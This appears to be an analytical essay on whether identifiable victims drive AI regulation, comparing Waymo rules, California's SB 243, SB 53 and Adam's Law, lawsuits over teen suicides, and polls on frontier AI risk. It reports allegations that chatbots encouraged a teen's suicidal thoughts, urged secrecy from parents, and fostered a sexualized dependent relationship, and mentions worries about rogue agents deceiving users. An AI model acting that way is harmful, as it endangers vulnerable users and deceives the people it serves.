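Many people say they want automated vehicles to be much safer than human drivers, even without having heard about any victim. In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan tested two explanations in three studies with 4,566 participants: algorithm aversion and the better-than-average effect, the tendency of most people to rate themselves above average. Participants distrusted algorithms and thought they drove far better than average. Only 11% would ride in an automated vehicle that was 10% safer than the average driver.

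In 1981 the psychologist Ola Svenson reported a better-than-average effect among drivers. In his study, 88% of a group of American students and 77% of a Swedish group considered themselves safer than the median driver in their group, although only half of a group can be safer than its median.

This belief makes an automated vehicle look dangerous even to someone who understands the statistics. Suppose a driver thinks she crashes half as often as the average driver. A car that crashes 10% less often than average would then seem 1.8 times as dangerous as her own driving (0.9/0.5). The car must crash 50% less often than average to seem as safe as she is. If she also gives machine-caused crashes 1.54 times the weight of her own, the required reduction rises to about 68%.

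But she may well be right about her driving. Suppose nine drivers in ten crash once every 40 years and the tenth crashes once every four. The average is about one crash every 21 years, so the first nine crash about half as often as average. Real crashes are also concentrated among drivers who are drunk, tired or reckless. A sober and careful driver can therefore have good reason to refuse a car that is only 10% safer than average, and the 11% figure probably overstates how irrational people are.

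Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan also tried to correct the biases, with little success. They concluded that advocates of automated vehicles may have emphasized safety too much, and that high demands for safety could delay a technology that would save lives.

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) gave 499 people descriptions of traffic risks at various levels, for either self-driving or human-driven vehicles, and asked whether the risk was acceptable. Each participant judged only one kind of vehicle and was not asked to compare self-driving cars with their own driving. The researchers then compared the risk levels that equal shares of the two groups accepted. By this measure, self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. For half of the participants to accept the risk more fully, it had to be about one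 hundredth of the existing traffic risk.

Waymo's reported record meets the first of these standards but not the second. Its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which makes them about 5.6 times as safe by that measure, and they are about 20 times as safe when measured by serious crashes. A hundredfold improvement would require 99% fewer crashes. So a regulator who wanted to fully satisfy half of Liu's participants might keep restricting Waymo even if its average figures were right. But participants could ask for more safety in a survey without giving anything up, and they did not have to consider the people who would die in ordinary cars while companies worked toward the higher standard.

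Experts can hold demanding standards too. Reimer told Sataua that human drivers are a reasonable starting point for measuring safety, but that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" if they are to expand. He also thought people were wrong to expect the technology to work perfectly, and blamed that expectation partly on how companies present it. He believed companies would earn more trust by being open about the cars' limits and the remote staff who help when the cars run into trouble.

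Seeing a machine make a mistake can be enough to put people off it. In *Algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants earned money by making predictions, such as how well business school students would perform, and could rely on either a statistical model or a human's forecasts. Those who had seen the model make predictions, including wrong ones, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human.

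The reaction to Waymo's freeway incidents resembles this, because its cars had a better overall record than human drivers and people saw them make an obvious mistake. But in the experiment, the model's record was on the same task participants were choosing a forecaster for, so abandoning the model cost them money. Waymo's record comes mostly from driving outside freeway construction zones. It could be reasonable to lose confidence in how its cars handle those zones after they repeated the mistake following a recall.

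Reluctance to ride also doesn't fully explain the rules, because someone who trusts her own driving more than a Waymo's can drive herself. A construction worker on Highway 101 can't choose who drives past him. For him, the relevant comparison is between Waymo's cars and the other drivers who pass the site, including the drunk and reckless ones, so overconfidence in his own driving shouldn't make Waymo's cars seem worse.

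## Deaths linked to chatbots and the laws that followed

Robotaxis and frontier models differ too much for a comparison of their rules to isolate the effect of having identifiable victims. Two chatbot-related laws that California passed in 2025 allow a closer comparison, because both apply to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. SB 243 regulates companion chatbots, and its author cited the suicide of a 14-year-old as a reason for the law. SB 53 deals with catastrophic risks from frontier models, which have no victims yet. If the psychological explanation is right, SB 243 should have come first and imposed stricter duties. It did impose stricter duties on the product, but Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 two weeks earlier.

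### The Setzer and Raine cases

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs the service, and Google, which had rehired the company's two founders. Garcia alleged that the chatbot had drawn her son into a sexualized and dependent relationship, and had not referred him to a crisis line when he told it he was thinking of suicide. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 a federal judge declined, at that early stage, to treat the output as protected speech, and let most of the claims proceed.

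The two companies agreed to settle in January 2026, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports. They also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. Court documents did not disclose the terms, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). No jury had decided whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death.

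Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT, which Adam had first used for homework, encouraged his suicidal thoughts, urged him to hide them from his family and gave him dangerous information. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

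OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. In its answer to his family's complaint, the company said that the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). It also argued that he had misused the product. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the complaint quoted his chats selectively, and that the company's response includes "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances".

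This defense puts responsibility on the user, who is also the victim. Nguyen's mock jurors also often blamed the user when they had to reassign an AI system's share of the fault. No court has yet tested the argument. A San Francisco judge coordinated the Raine case with 12 others in early 2026 (Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026)), and in August the court was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)).

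### The families before legislators

State senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 on January 30, 2025, three months after Garcia sued. In his statement for the legislature's analyses, he cited the Florida teenager's death as showing "just how dangerous this technology can be for children". Garcia appeared with him at a press conference and testified at several hearings.

On July 8 she told an Assembly committee that her son might still be alive if a law had required suicide protocols. The acting chair, Josh Lowenthal, replied, "your advocacy works", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). He and another member, Gail Pellerin, asked to become coauthors of the bill. A third member, Diane Dixon, later changed her vote from no to aye without giving a reason, and the committee passed the bill 11 to 1.

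This is weaker evidence than it seems that a victim's story moved legislators. Earlier that afternoon, Pellerin had also asked to coauthor a bill on immigration enforcement in hospitals, although its witnesses had named no victim. The full Senate had already passed SB 243 by 28 votes to 5 in June. Lowenthal and Padilla also gave reasons that did not depend on Sewell. Lowenthal cited a rise in youth suicide and compared the bill to speed limits, which he said start low and rise only after safety studies. Padilla argued that legislators had acted too late on tobacco and social media.

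The day after Adam's parents sued, Padilla described the case in a letter to colleagues, published by the California Senate (2025). He argued that it showed why the bill had to keep covering general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which people often use as companions. TechNet, a trade group, wanted to limit the definition to products designed for companionship, and it complained that the final version still included general-purpose models. Adam's death may have helped Padilla win this point, although he was defending wording already in the bill.

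Garcia and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, also testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on September 16, 2025. Six weeks later, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban companion chatbots for minors and make companies verify users' ages.

### What SB 243 requires and what legislators removed

The text of the law, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), forbids an operator to let a companion chatbot talk with anyone unless the operator has a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. An operator must also:

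- tell users that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person could be misled;
- remind users it knows are minors at least every three hours to take a break, and that they are talking to software;
- take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct;
- report its crisis referrals and protocols to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from July 2027.

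A person injured by a violation can sue for an order to stop it, attorney's fees, and actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. TechNet objected that a company could face suits over a glitch that delayed a reminder, and wanted only the attorney general to enforce the law.

The bill was much stricter that spring. The version described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) required regular third-party audits and reminders for adults as well as children. It also required operators to take steps to stop chatbots from encouraging people to use them more, and to report how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide. The final law instead requires a public count of how often operators referred users to help, which will not show how often chatbots raised the subject.

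Legislators made many of these cuts on September 4, nine days after the Raines sued. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025) says that the Assembly's amendments "significantly narrow" the bill. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support and called the remaining provisions "little more than value signaling", according to the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025). The bill became weaker soon after the lawsuit, which is evidence against the idea that public sympathy for a victim determines how strict a law is.

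Industry pressure and constitutional law are both likely reasons for the cuts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the ban on encouraging engagement restricted speech and that a court would probably not uphold it. Padilla had told the July hearing that he was working to protect the bill from such a challenge.

The Assembly passed the narrower bill 59 to 1 on September 10. Fewer members voted against it than in the Senate, but we can't tell how much of the change came from the publicity about Adam and how much from the weaker text.

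The surviving duties closely match Sewell's case. Garcia had testified that the chatbot neither referred her son to a hotline nor told him it wasn't human, and the law addresses both failures. The law fits Adam's case less well because, if OpenAI's account is right, ChatGPT had already given him the kind of referral it requires.

### SB 243 and SB 53 compared

SB 53, by contrast, grew out of a report by independent scholars whom the state had asked for advice on frontier AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, could explain the problem without the testimony of a bereaved family.

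| | SB 243: companion chatbots | SB 53: frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on the product | A suicide protocol, disclosures, break reminders and limits on sexual content for known minors | None on what a model may do; large developers must publish and follow their own safety plans |
| Who can sue | Anyone injured by a violation | The attorney general; employees can sue over retaliation for whistleblowing |
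| Money at stake | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus attorney's fees | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Time from introduction to signature | 256 days (January 30 to October 13, 2025) | 265 days (January 7 to September 29, 2025) |

SB 243 is stricter on the first two points. It specifies some of what a companion chatbot must do, whereas each frontier developer decides what its own safety plan contains. It also lets people harmed by a violation sue without waiting for an official to act.

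The penalties are harder to rank. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is a thousand times the minimum award under SB 243, but violations of SB 243 can be far more numerous. If a company failed to send one required reminder to each of 10,000 minors, and all of them could show an injury, the minimum awards would total $10 million. But showing that a missed reminder injured someone could be difficult. SB 53's strictest rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

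The law with identifiable victims did not pass much faster than SB 53. The nine-day difference in the table means little, because under California's legislative calendar most bills are introduced early in the year and signed in the fall. Wiener added the main transparency duties to SB 53 only in July, so those provisions became law in less than three months. But he had already been working on the issue. In 2024 Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm.

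The two laws also took effect on the same day, January 1, 2026, which counts against the prediction that harms with named victims get binding rules before other harms do. The remaining support for the psychological explanation comes from what the two laws require.

### Adam's Law

On the day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, among other dangers. Newsom said this might amount to banning children from using companion chatbots at all. Legislators knew about the same deaths when they considered both bills, so the deaths can't explain why only one became law.

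After the veto, Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group that had cosponsored the bill, proposed a ballot measure based on it, and OpenAI proposed a milder, competing one. In January 2026 they combined their efforts. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety* called this surprising, because OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed the group's bill the year before. Voters might now set the rules instead of legislators.

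In February Padilla introduced SB 1119, later known as Adam's Law. Bauer-Kahan, who co-authored the bill, said in a statement from the Office of Assemblymember Wicks (2026) that Adam's death was "not an edge case; it is a warning". She was using one identified victim as evidence about children not yet identified, an inference people have to make before sympathy for a victim can support a rule.

Newsom signed the bill on September 10, 2026, at an event where Adam's mother, Maria Raine, held his photograph. The bill limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires safety plans and built-in mental health resources, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, its operator must alert the child's parents. Companies that fail to act could be liable. The duty to alert parents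 addresses a gap in SB 243, because Adam's parents say that ChatGPT encouraged him to hide his thoughts from them.

OpenAI supported SB 1119 and, in a letter to Newsom, praised the bill for recognizing that "AI is not social media" and for setting safeguards suited to how young people use AI. This support makes it hard to credit Adam's story alone for the stricter law, because a company that expects regulation, faces 13 coordinated suits and might lose at the ballot has practical reasons to prefer a statute it finds acceptable. But the publicity about Adam's death may have helped create all three pressures.

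### Florida and eight more states

State attorneys general have also sued OpenAI without waiting for new laws. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The eight filed separately but share lawyers, and large parts of their complaints are identical, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

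The complaints mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They also allege that ChatGPT promoted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions, and that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. OpenAI has pointed to its protections for young users and said it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

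Besides injuries to people, the complaints cite the danger of "rogue" agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own and might commit computer crimes or deceive their users. Iowa devotes a separate count to OpenAI's testing of such agents. These allegations are closer to the concerns behind SB 53, but they reached state courts in suits that emphasize harm to children. Attention to a risk with known victims can therefore extend to a risk that has none.

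Existing law also offers an explanation for the suits that doesn't depend on sympathy. Attorneys general can already sue companies for misleading consumers, and they had recently settled with Meta over similar claims about children and social media. Bernard and Hendrix suggest that the settlement may have made attorneys general more willing to bring such cases. These laws are harder to use against a frontier developer that has harmed nobody, unless it has misled the public about its precautions.

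### Children, evidence and cost

Chatbot harms differ from frontier catastrophe in more than having named victims. The most obvious alternative explanation is that legislators care especially about children. An Assembly analysis of SB 243 described a Belgian father in his thirties who died after long conversations with a chatbot. His story was as vivid as Sewell's, and the press reported it in 2023, but California legislators did not pass a law in response. When they narrowed SB 243, they dropped the three-hour reminders for adults and kept them for minors. Both facts fit a concern for children better than a general concern for identified victims, although the Belgian man also lived much farther from California than Sewell did.

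A second difference is that a chatbot keeps a written record of what it told a user, which a court or legislature can examine. The record doesn't settle what caused a death. In the Raine case, the family points to the messages that OpenAI's system flagged, and OpenAI points to the referrals. But legislators can see from the record which safeguards failed. They have no such record of a frontier catastrophe.

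Cost also matters, and a hotline referral or a break reminder is cheap to provide. At the July hearing, TechNet's representative complained about the cost of verifying users' ages but could not give a figure, and Lowenthal pointed out that SB 243 didn't require age verification. The state health department expected to handle the new reports with its existing staff.

But low compliance costs can't by themselves explain why SB 243 regulates the product and SB 53 doesn't, because publishing a safety plan is also cheap. They better explain which bills became law. Newsom vetoed the more demanding bill on frontier risk in 2024 and, despite named victims, the more demanding bill on children's chatbots (AB 1064) in 2025. He signed a milder bill on each subject, including SB 53 on frontier risk, which had no named victims.

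The legislative record best supports the view that victims had a limited influence on these laws. Sewell's death came before SB 243, Padilla cited it as the bill's author, and the bill's duties match what went wrong in that case. Adam's death helped Padilla defend the bill's coverage of ChatGPT, and the next law was named after him. But the deaths may have influenced legislators partly by informing them rather than by arousing sympathy. Even a legislator who felt nothing for either boy could have learned from their cases that a chatbot might not refer a suicidal user to a crisis line, or that parents might not know what their child was telling it.

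### Laws named after victims

American legislators have named laws after victims for decades. New Jersey enacted Megan's Law in October 1994, about three months after a neighbor with earlier convictions for sex offenses murdered seven-year-old Megan Kanka. The law required the authorities to notify residents about certain sex offenders living nearby. Other bills named after victims have taken years or failed to pass. The Brady bill on handgun purchases, named after a White House press secretary who had been shot in the head, was first introduced in Congress in 1987 and became law in 1993. The George Floyd Justice in Policing Act passed the House twice but never passed the Senate.

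Examples like these can't show whether a victim's name speeds up a bill. People remember Megan's Law partly because it passed, and they forget most failed bills along with their names. Legislators may also save a victim's name for bills they already expect to pass. A fair test would compare bills with and without victims' names, matched by subject, sponsor, cost and opposition, and would include bills that failed. No such study appears to have been published.

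Researchers have mostly studied whom these laws honor and whether they work. Teresa Kulig and Francis Cullen found in *Where Is Latisha's Law?* (2017) that the laws rarely honor Black victims, which suggests that legislators or the public respond to some identifiable victims more than others. Kristen Zgoba and colleagues evaluated Megan's Law in New Jersey in 2008 and found no demonstrable reduction in repeat sex offenses. Timothy Griffin and Monica Miller coined the term "crime control theater" for measures that appear to control crime but don't. Their main example was AMBER Alert, the American system for publicizing child abductions, named after a murdered girl.

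Two California bills allow a small comparison. The Senate passed Adam's Law 39 to 0, according to *Companion chatbots* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026). Padilla had another companion chatbot bill that year, SB 300, which would strengthen SB 243's rules on sexual content and doesn't carry a victim's name. The Senate passed it 38 to 0, according to the committee. With support that broad, Adam's name could hardly have added votes in the Senate, although it may have helped the bill gain attention or survive negotiations with the industry.

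## Catastrophe from frontier AI: a risk with no victims to point to

Frontier AI has not caused a catastrophe, so there are no victims to name a law after and no parents to testify. Most Americans still say they worry about this risk, and large majorities want rules, although people should worry little and demand few rules if the psychological explanation is right. But few of them base their vote on the issue, and the law still requires much less of frontier developers than California requires of Waymo.

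### Why people might worry too little

One good reason to expect neglect was that people judge what could happen by what has happened to them. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, applied research on everyday hazards to disasters that could end civilization. People who live on flood plains often refuse flood insurance even when the government heavily subsidizes it. The geographer Robert Kates suggested in 1962 that they can't imagine a flood they have never experienced, so they prepare for losses no greater than those from the worst recent flood. This is an extreme case of the availability heuristic, in which people have no examples to remember. Similarly, a long run of minor AI failures might reassure people about a major one.

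People may also fail to respond to the number of victims. *If I look at the mass I will never act* (Slovic, 2007) tries to explain why the world repeatedly fails to stop genocide. People will make great efforts to rescue one person, but often become indifferent when that person is "one of many", which Slovic calls psychic numbing. In one experiment he describes, people said how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. Respondents were in effect willing to spend about $1,100 per life in the first case and $100 in the second.

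Those answers may partly reflect the share of the group saved, which Jenni and Loewenstein thought might explain the whole identifiable victim effect. Slovic also suspected that concern could collapse as the numbers grow, instead of rising more slowly. He relied partly on the experiments comparing one child with many, but larger replications have not reproduced their results.

A simple model shows how strong the numbing would have to be. Suppose that concern about *N* deaths grows in proportion to *N*ᵃ. If *a* is 1, every death counts fully. If *a* is 0.5, ten thousand deaths feel only 100 times as bad as one. Now compare one certain robotaxi death with a 1% chance, chosen only for illustration, that a frontier catastrophe kills all 8 billion people. With *a* at 0.5, the robotaxi death scores 1 and the catastrophe scores

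0.01 × √8,000,000,000 ≈ 894.

The exponent would have to fall to about 0.2 for the two to score the same. With *a* at 0.5, the probability of the catastrophe would have to be below about 1 in 89,000 for the robotaxi death to matter more. So moderate numbing alone can't explain why robotaxis are treated more strictly. People would also have to consider the catastrophe extremely unlikely, or not think about it at all.

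The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) argued in *The tragedy of the uncommons* that societies mismanage rare catastrophes because nobody remembers one, large numbers numb people, and lawsuits deter such disasters too little. Suppose an accident would kill a million people, and a court valued each death at $10 million. The loss would be $10 trillion, but a company worth $1 trillion could pay only a tenth of it. If the yearly chance of the accident were 1 in 1,000, the expected harm would be $10 billion a year, but the company's expected liability would be at most $1 billion. The company would save money by refusing a precaution that removed the risk for $2 billion a year. The threat of damages could push Tesla toward a better camera, but it deters less well when the possible harm is more than a company can pay.

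Wiener also expected the public to worry less than experts about rare catastrophes. This would reverse the usual debate about risk, in which the public tends to worry more than experts about vivid dangers it has experienced.

### Extinction and near-extinction

The most direct experiments on how people judge such catastrophes build on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference was much greater between the second and third outcomes than between the first and second, because extinction would also prevent all future generations. *Psychology of existential risk* (Schubert, 2018) explains that Parfit expected most people to disagree because they would focus on the individuals who die.

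Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this on 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and British universities. They changed the second outcome to a catastrophe that kills 80% of people. Participants ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who put peace first and extinction last then said which difference was greater, the one between peace and the catastrophe or the one between the catastrophe and extinction. Anyone who chose the second considered extinction uniquely bad. In the largest experiment, the researchers varied the story.

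| Version of the story | Share who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| A catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | About 23% |
| A catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of zebras | About 44% |
| A virus sterilizes 80% or 100% of people | About 47% |
| The first version, with a reminder to consider long-term consequences | About 50% |
| The first version, with a far better future if humanity survives | About 77% |

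Participants' answers changed a lot when nobody died immediately or when the story drew attention to the future. The researchers concluded that people focus on immediate deaths and suffering unless something prompts them to think about the future.

This result is consistent with caring about large numbers of deaths. In a world of 8 billion people, the first catastrophe kills 6.4 billion and extinction kills 1.6 billion more, so someone who counted every immediate death equally would also judge the first loss to be greater than the additional loss from extinction. The experiments show that people give little spontaneous weight to future generations, but they don't show that people care too little about mass death. Participants did think that human extinction needs to be prevented.

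That result also indicates that most of Schubert's participants didn't share an attitude Yudkowsky has observed in some people. He wrote that the idea of extinction seems to trigger a "different mode of thinking", in which people who would never hurt a child say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. The difference between extinction and near-extinction hardly matters for regulation, since a catastrophe far smaller than either would justify strict rules.

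### What Americans say about the risk

Polls contradict the prediction that people worry little about catastrophes without victims. Quinnipiac University Poll surveyed 1,202 American adults in late September 2026 for *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 73% were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Only 11% were not concerned at all.

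The poll also found that 86% favored making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Asked about pace, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys from that year because a single poll question can mislead. Roser included only polls with randomly recruited participants, not those that anyone could sign up for. In all five, more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively, though the size of the gap depended on the wording. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% took the middle option. Concern was common in both parties, with 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans more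 concerned than excited.

Roser takes the Quinnipiac result to mean that most Americans believe AI could threaten humanity's survival. That reading is fair if "could" implies no particular probability. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand, or who had never thought about it before the poll, may still say they are somewhat concerned. The 38% who were very concerned are better evidence of real worry.

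Publicity may explain some of the concern, since Quinnipiac's pollsters noted that their survey followed recent warnings about rogue AI agents. But many people worried before that. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 about AI causing the end of humanity, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026. News that reached everyone equally should have raised both figures, so the change is probably related to politics too.

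The same Quinnipiac respondents were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing so (33%). The first category would include a frontier catastrophe such as a terrorist using a frontier model to make a biological weapon, so these figures don't show that a majority dismissed catastrophe.

Wiener's expectation that experts would worry more than the public is harder to check, because surveys of experts collect probability estimates rather than levels of concern. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate was a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly bad outcome. A researcher who gave that answer would presumably tell Quinnipiac they were at least somewhat concerned. There is little sign that experts see a danger the public has missed.

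### Whether warnings crowd out other harms

Some critics of catastrophe warnings say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and disinformation. If people had a fixed amount of concern, attention to identified victims might also leave less for statistical ones.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) tested the complaint in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate harms, or described its benefits, then rated how much various risks worried them. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about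 catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

The psychological explanation is partly right, since people do worry more about harms that are already happening. But the headlines in the experiment increased concern without describing an actual catastrophe. A warning can apparently have some of the same effect as a precedent, though participants gave their ratings soon after reading, so the experiment shows this only for the first few minutes.

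The experiments studied individuals. But a legislature can hold only so many committee hearings and votes, so a bill on chatbots could displace one on frontier models even if no voter's concern changed.

### Concern and votes

People can tell a pollster that AI might threaten humanity without giving anything up, so stated concern is a poor guide to how they vote. In an October AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults, 35% named AI among the most important issues in their midterm vote, compared with 85% for the economy and 84% for the cost of living, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). In a poll after the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI ranked last among the issues that had driven people's votes, at 1%, according to Mills' *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026).

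The two figures probably differ because the first survey let people name many issues. Someone can consider AI important and still base their vote on grocery prices.

Congressional staff seem to have expected this. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a survey published in the spring, 6% of senior staff listed AI and data centers among the three issues that would matter most to voters, while 93% listed inflation. The parties also gave voters little reason to choose between them on AI. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party's approach to AI policy.

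Voters were dissatisfied with existing AI rules. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65% of respondents thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. According to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that most voters wanted new regulations. When Buchanan's firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

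In November 2026, the side opposing data center development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. No known victim was involved, but a data center is large, nearby and easy to picture. Voters also had practical objections, including electricity bills and water use, and the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily warned against dismissing these as irrational. The votes are therefore poor evidence that people demanded rules to prevent a catastrophe from frontier AI. They show that dislike of AI can become strict local policy when voters get to decide and local governments already have the power to act.

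Voters' low interest in frontier AI risk can't alone explain why robotaxis are regulated more strictly, because there is no sign that many Californians choose a governor based on Waymo either. But the DMV can restrict Waymo's permit without the approval of voters or the legislature. Strict rules on frontier models need a new law, and legislators have less reason to work on one if their constituents vote on other issues.

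### What the law requires of frontier developers

In September 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have been the strictest American law on frontier models. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, maintain the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The attorney general could have sued over an imminent threat to public safety before anyone was hurt.

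In his veto, Newsom objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security because smaller specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it didn't consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, so even basic uses of a large model would have faced strict standards. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

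In his veto message, Newsom agreed with the bill's author that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. His objections could have been cover for pleasing the industry, since OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed the bill. Either way, the message is not evidence that he ignored the risk of catastrophe from frontier AI because he couldn't picture its victims.

A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish and follow their own safety plans but gives no agency the power to stop a model's release. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, and send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single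 incident. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or notify the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's RAISE Act lost its strictest provision before it became final. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to replace most of its text with duties similar to those in SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

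Proposals in Congress have become stricter, but none has passed. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose duties included independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

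By December there were three major proposals. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Main demands | Could the government stop a release? |
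|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | Reasonable care, a way to shut models down, outside audits | Yes, through a court |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Published safety plans, incident reports | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Published safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Before Congress | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Yes |
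| MONITOR Act | Before Congress | Government approval before release | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions | Yes |

The federal government has been stricter in practice than these laws suggest. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. But under an informal arrangement, a company has no fixed standard to meet and no guaranteed hearing, and the next administration can drop the arrangement without a vote. By contrast, California's rules for Waymo specify the grounds for a restriction and the right to challenge it.

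### Other reasons for light rules

The probability of a catastrophe from frontier AI is much more disputed than the risk of a car crash. In Grace's survey, more than a third of researchers put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 10% or higher, while many others considered it very unlikely. A regulator weighing a rule's benefits against its costs would reach opposite conclusions depending on which researchers she believed. When Newsom demanded evidence, he was partly asking for something more reliable than these estimates.

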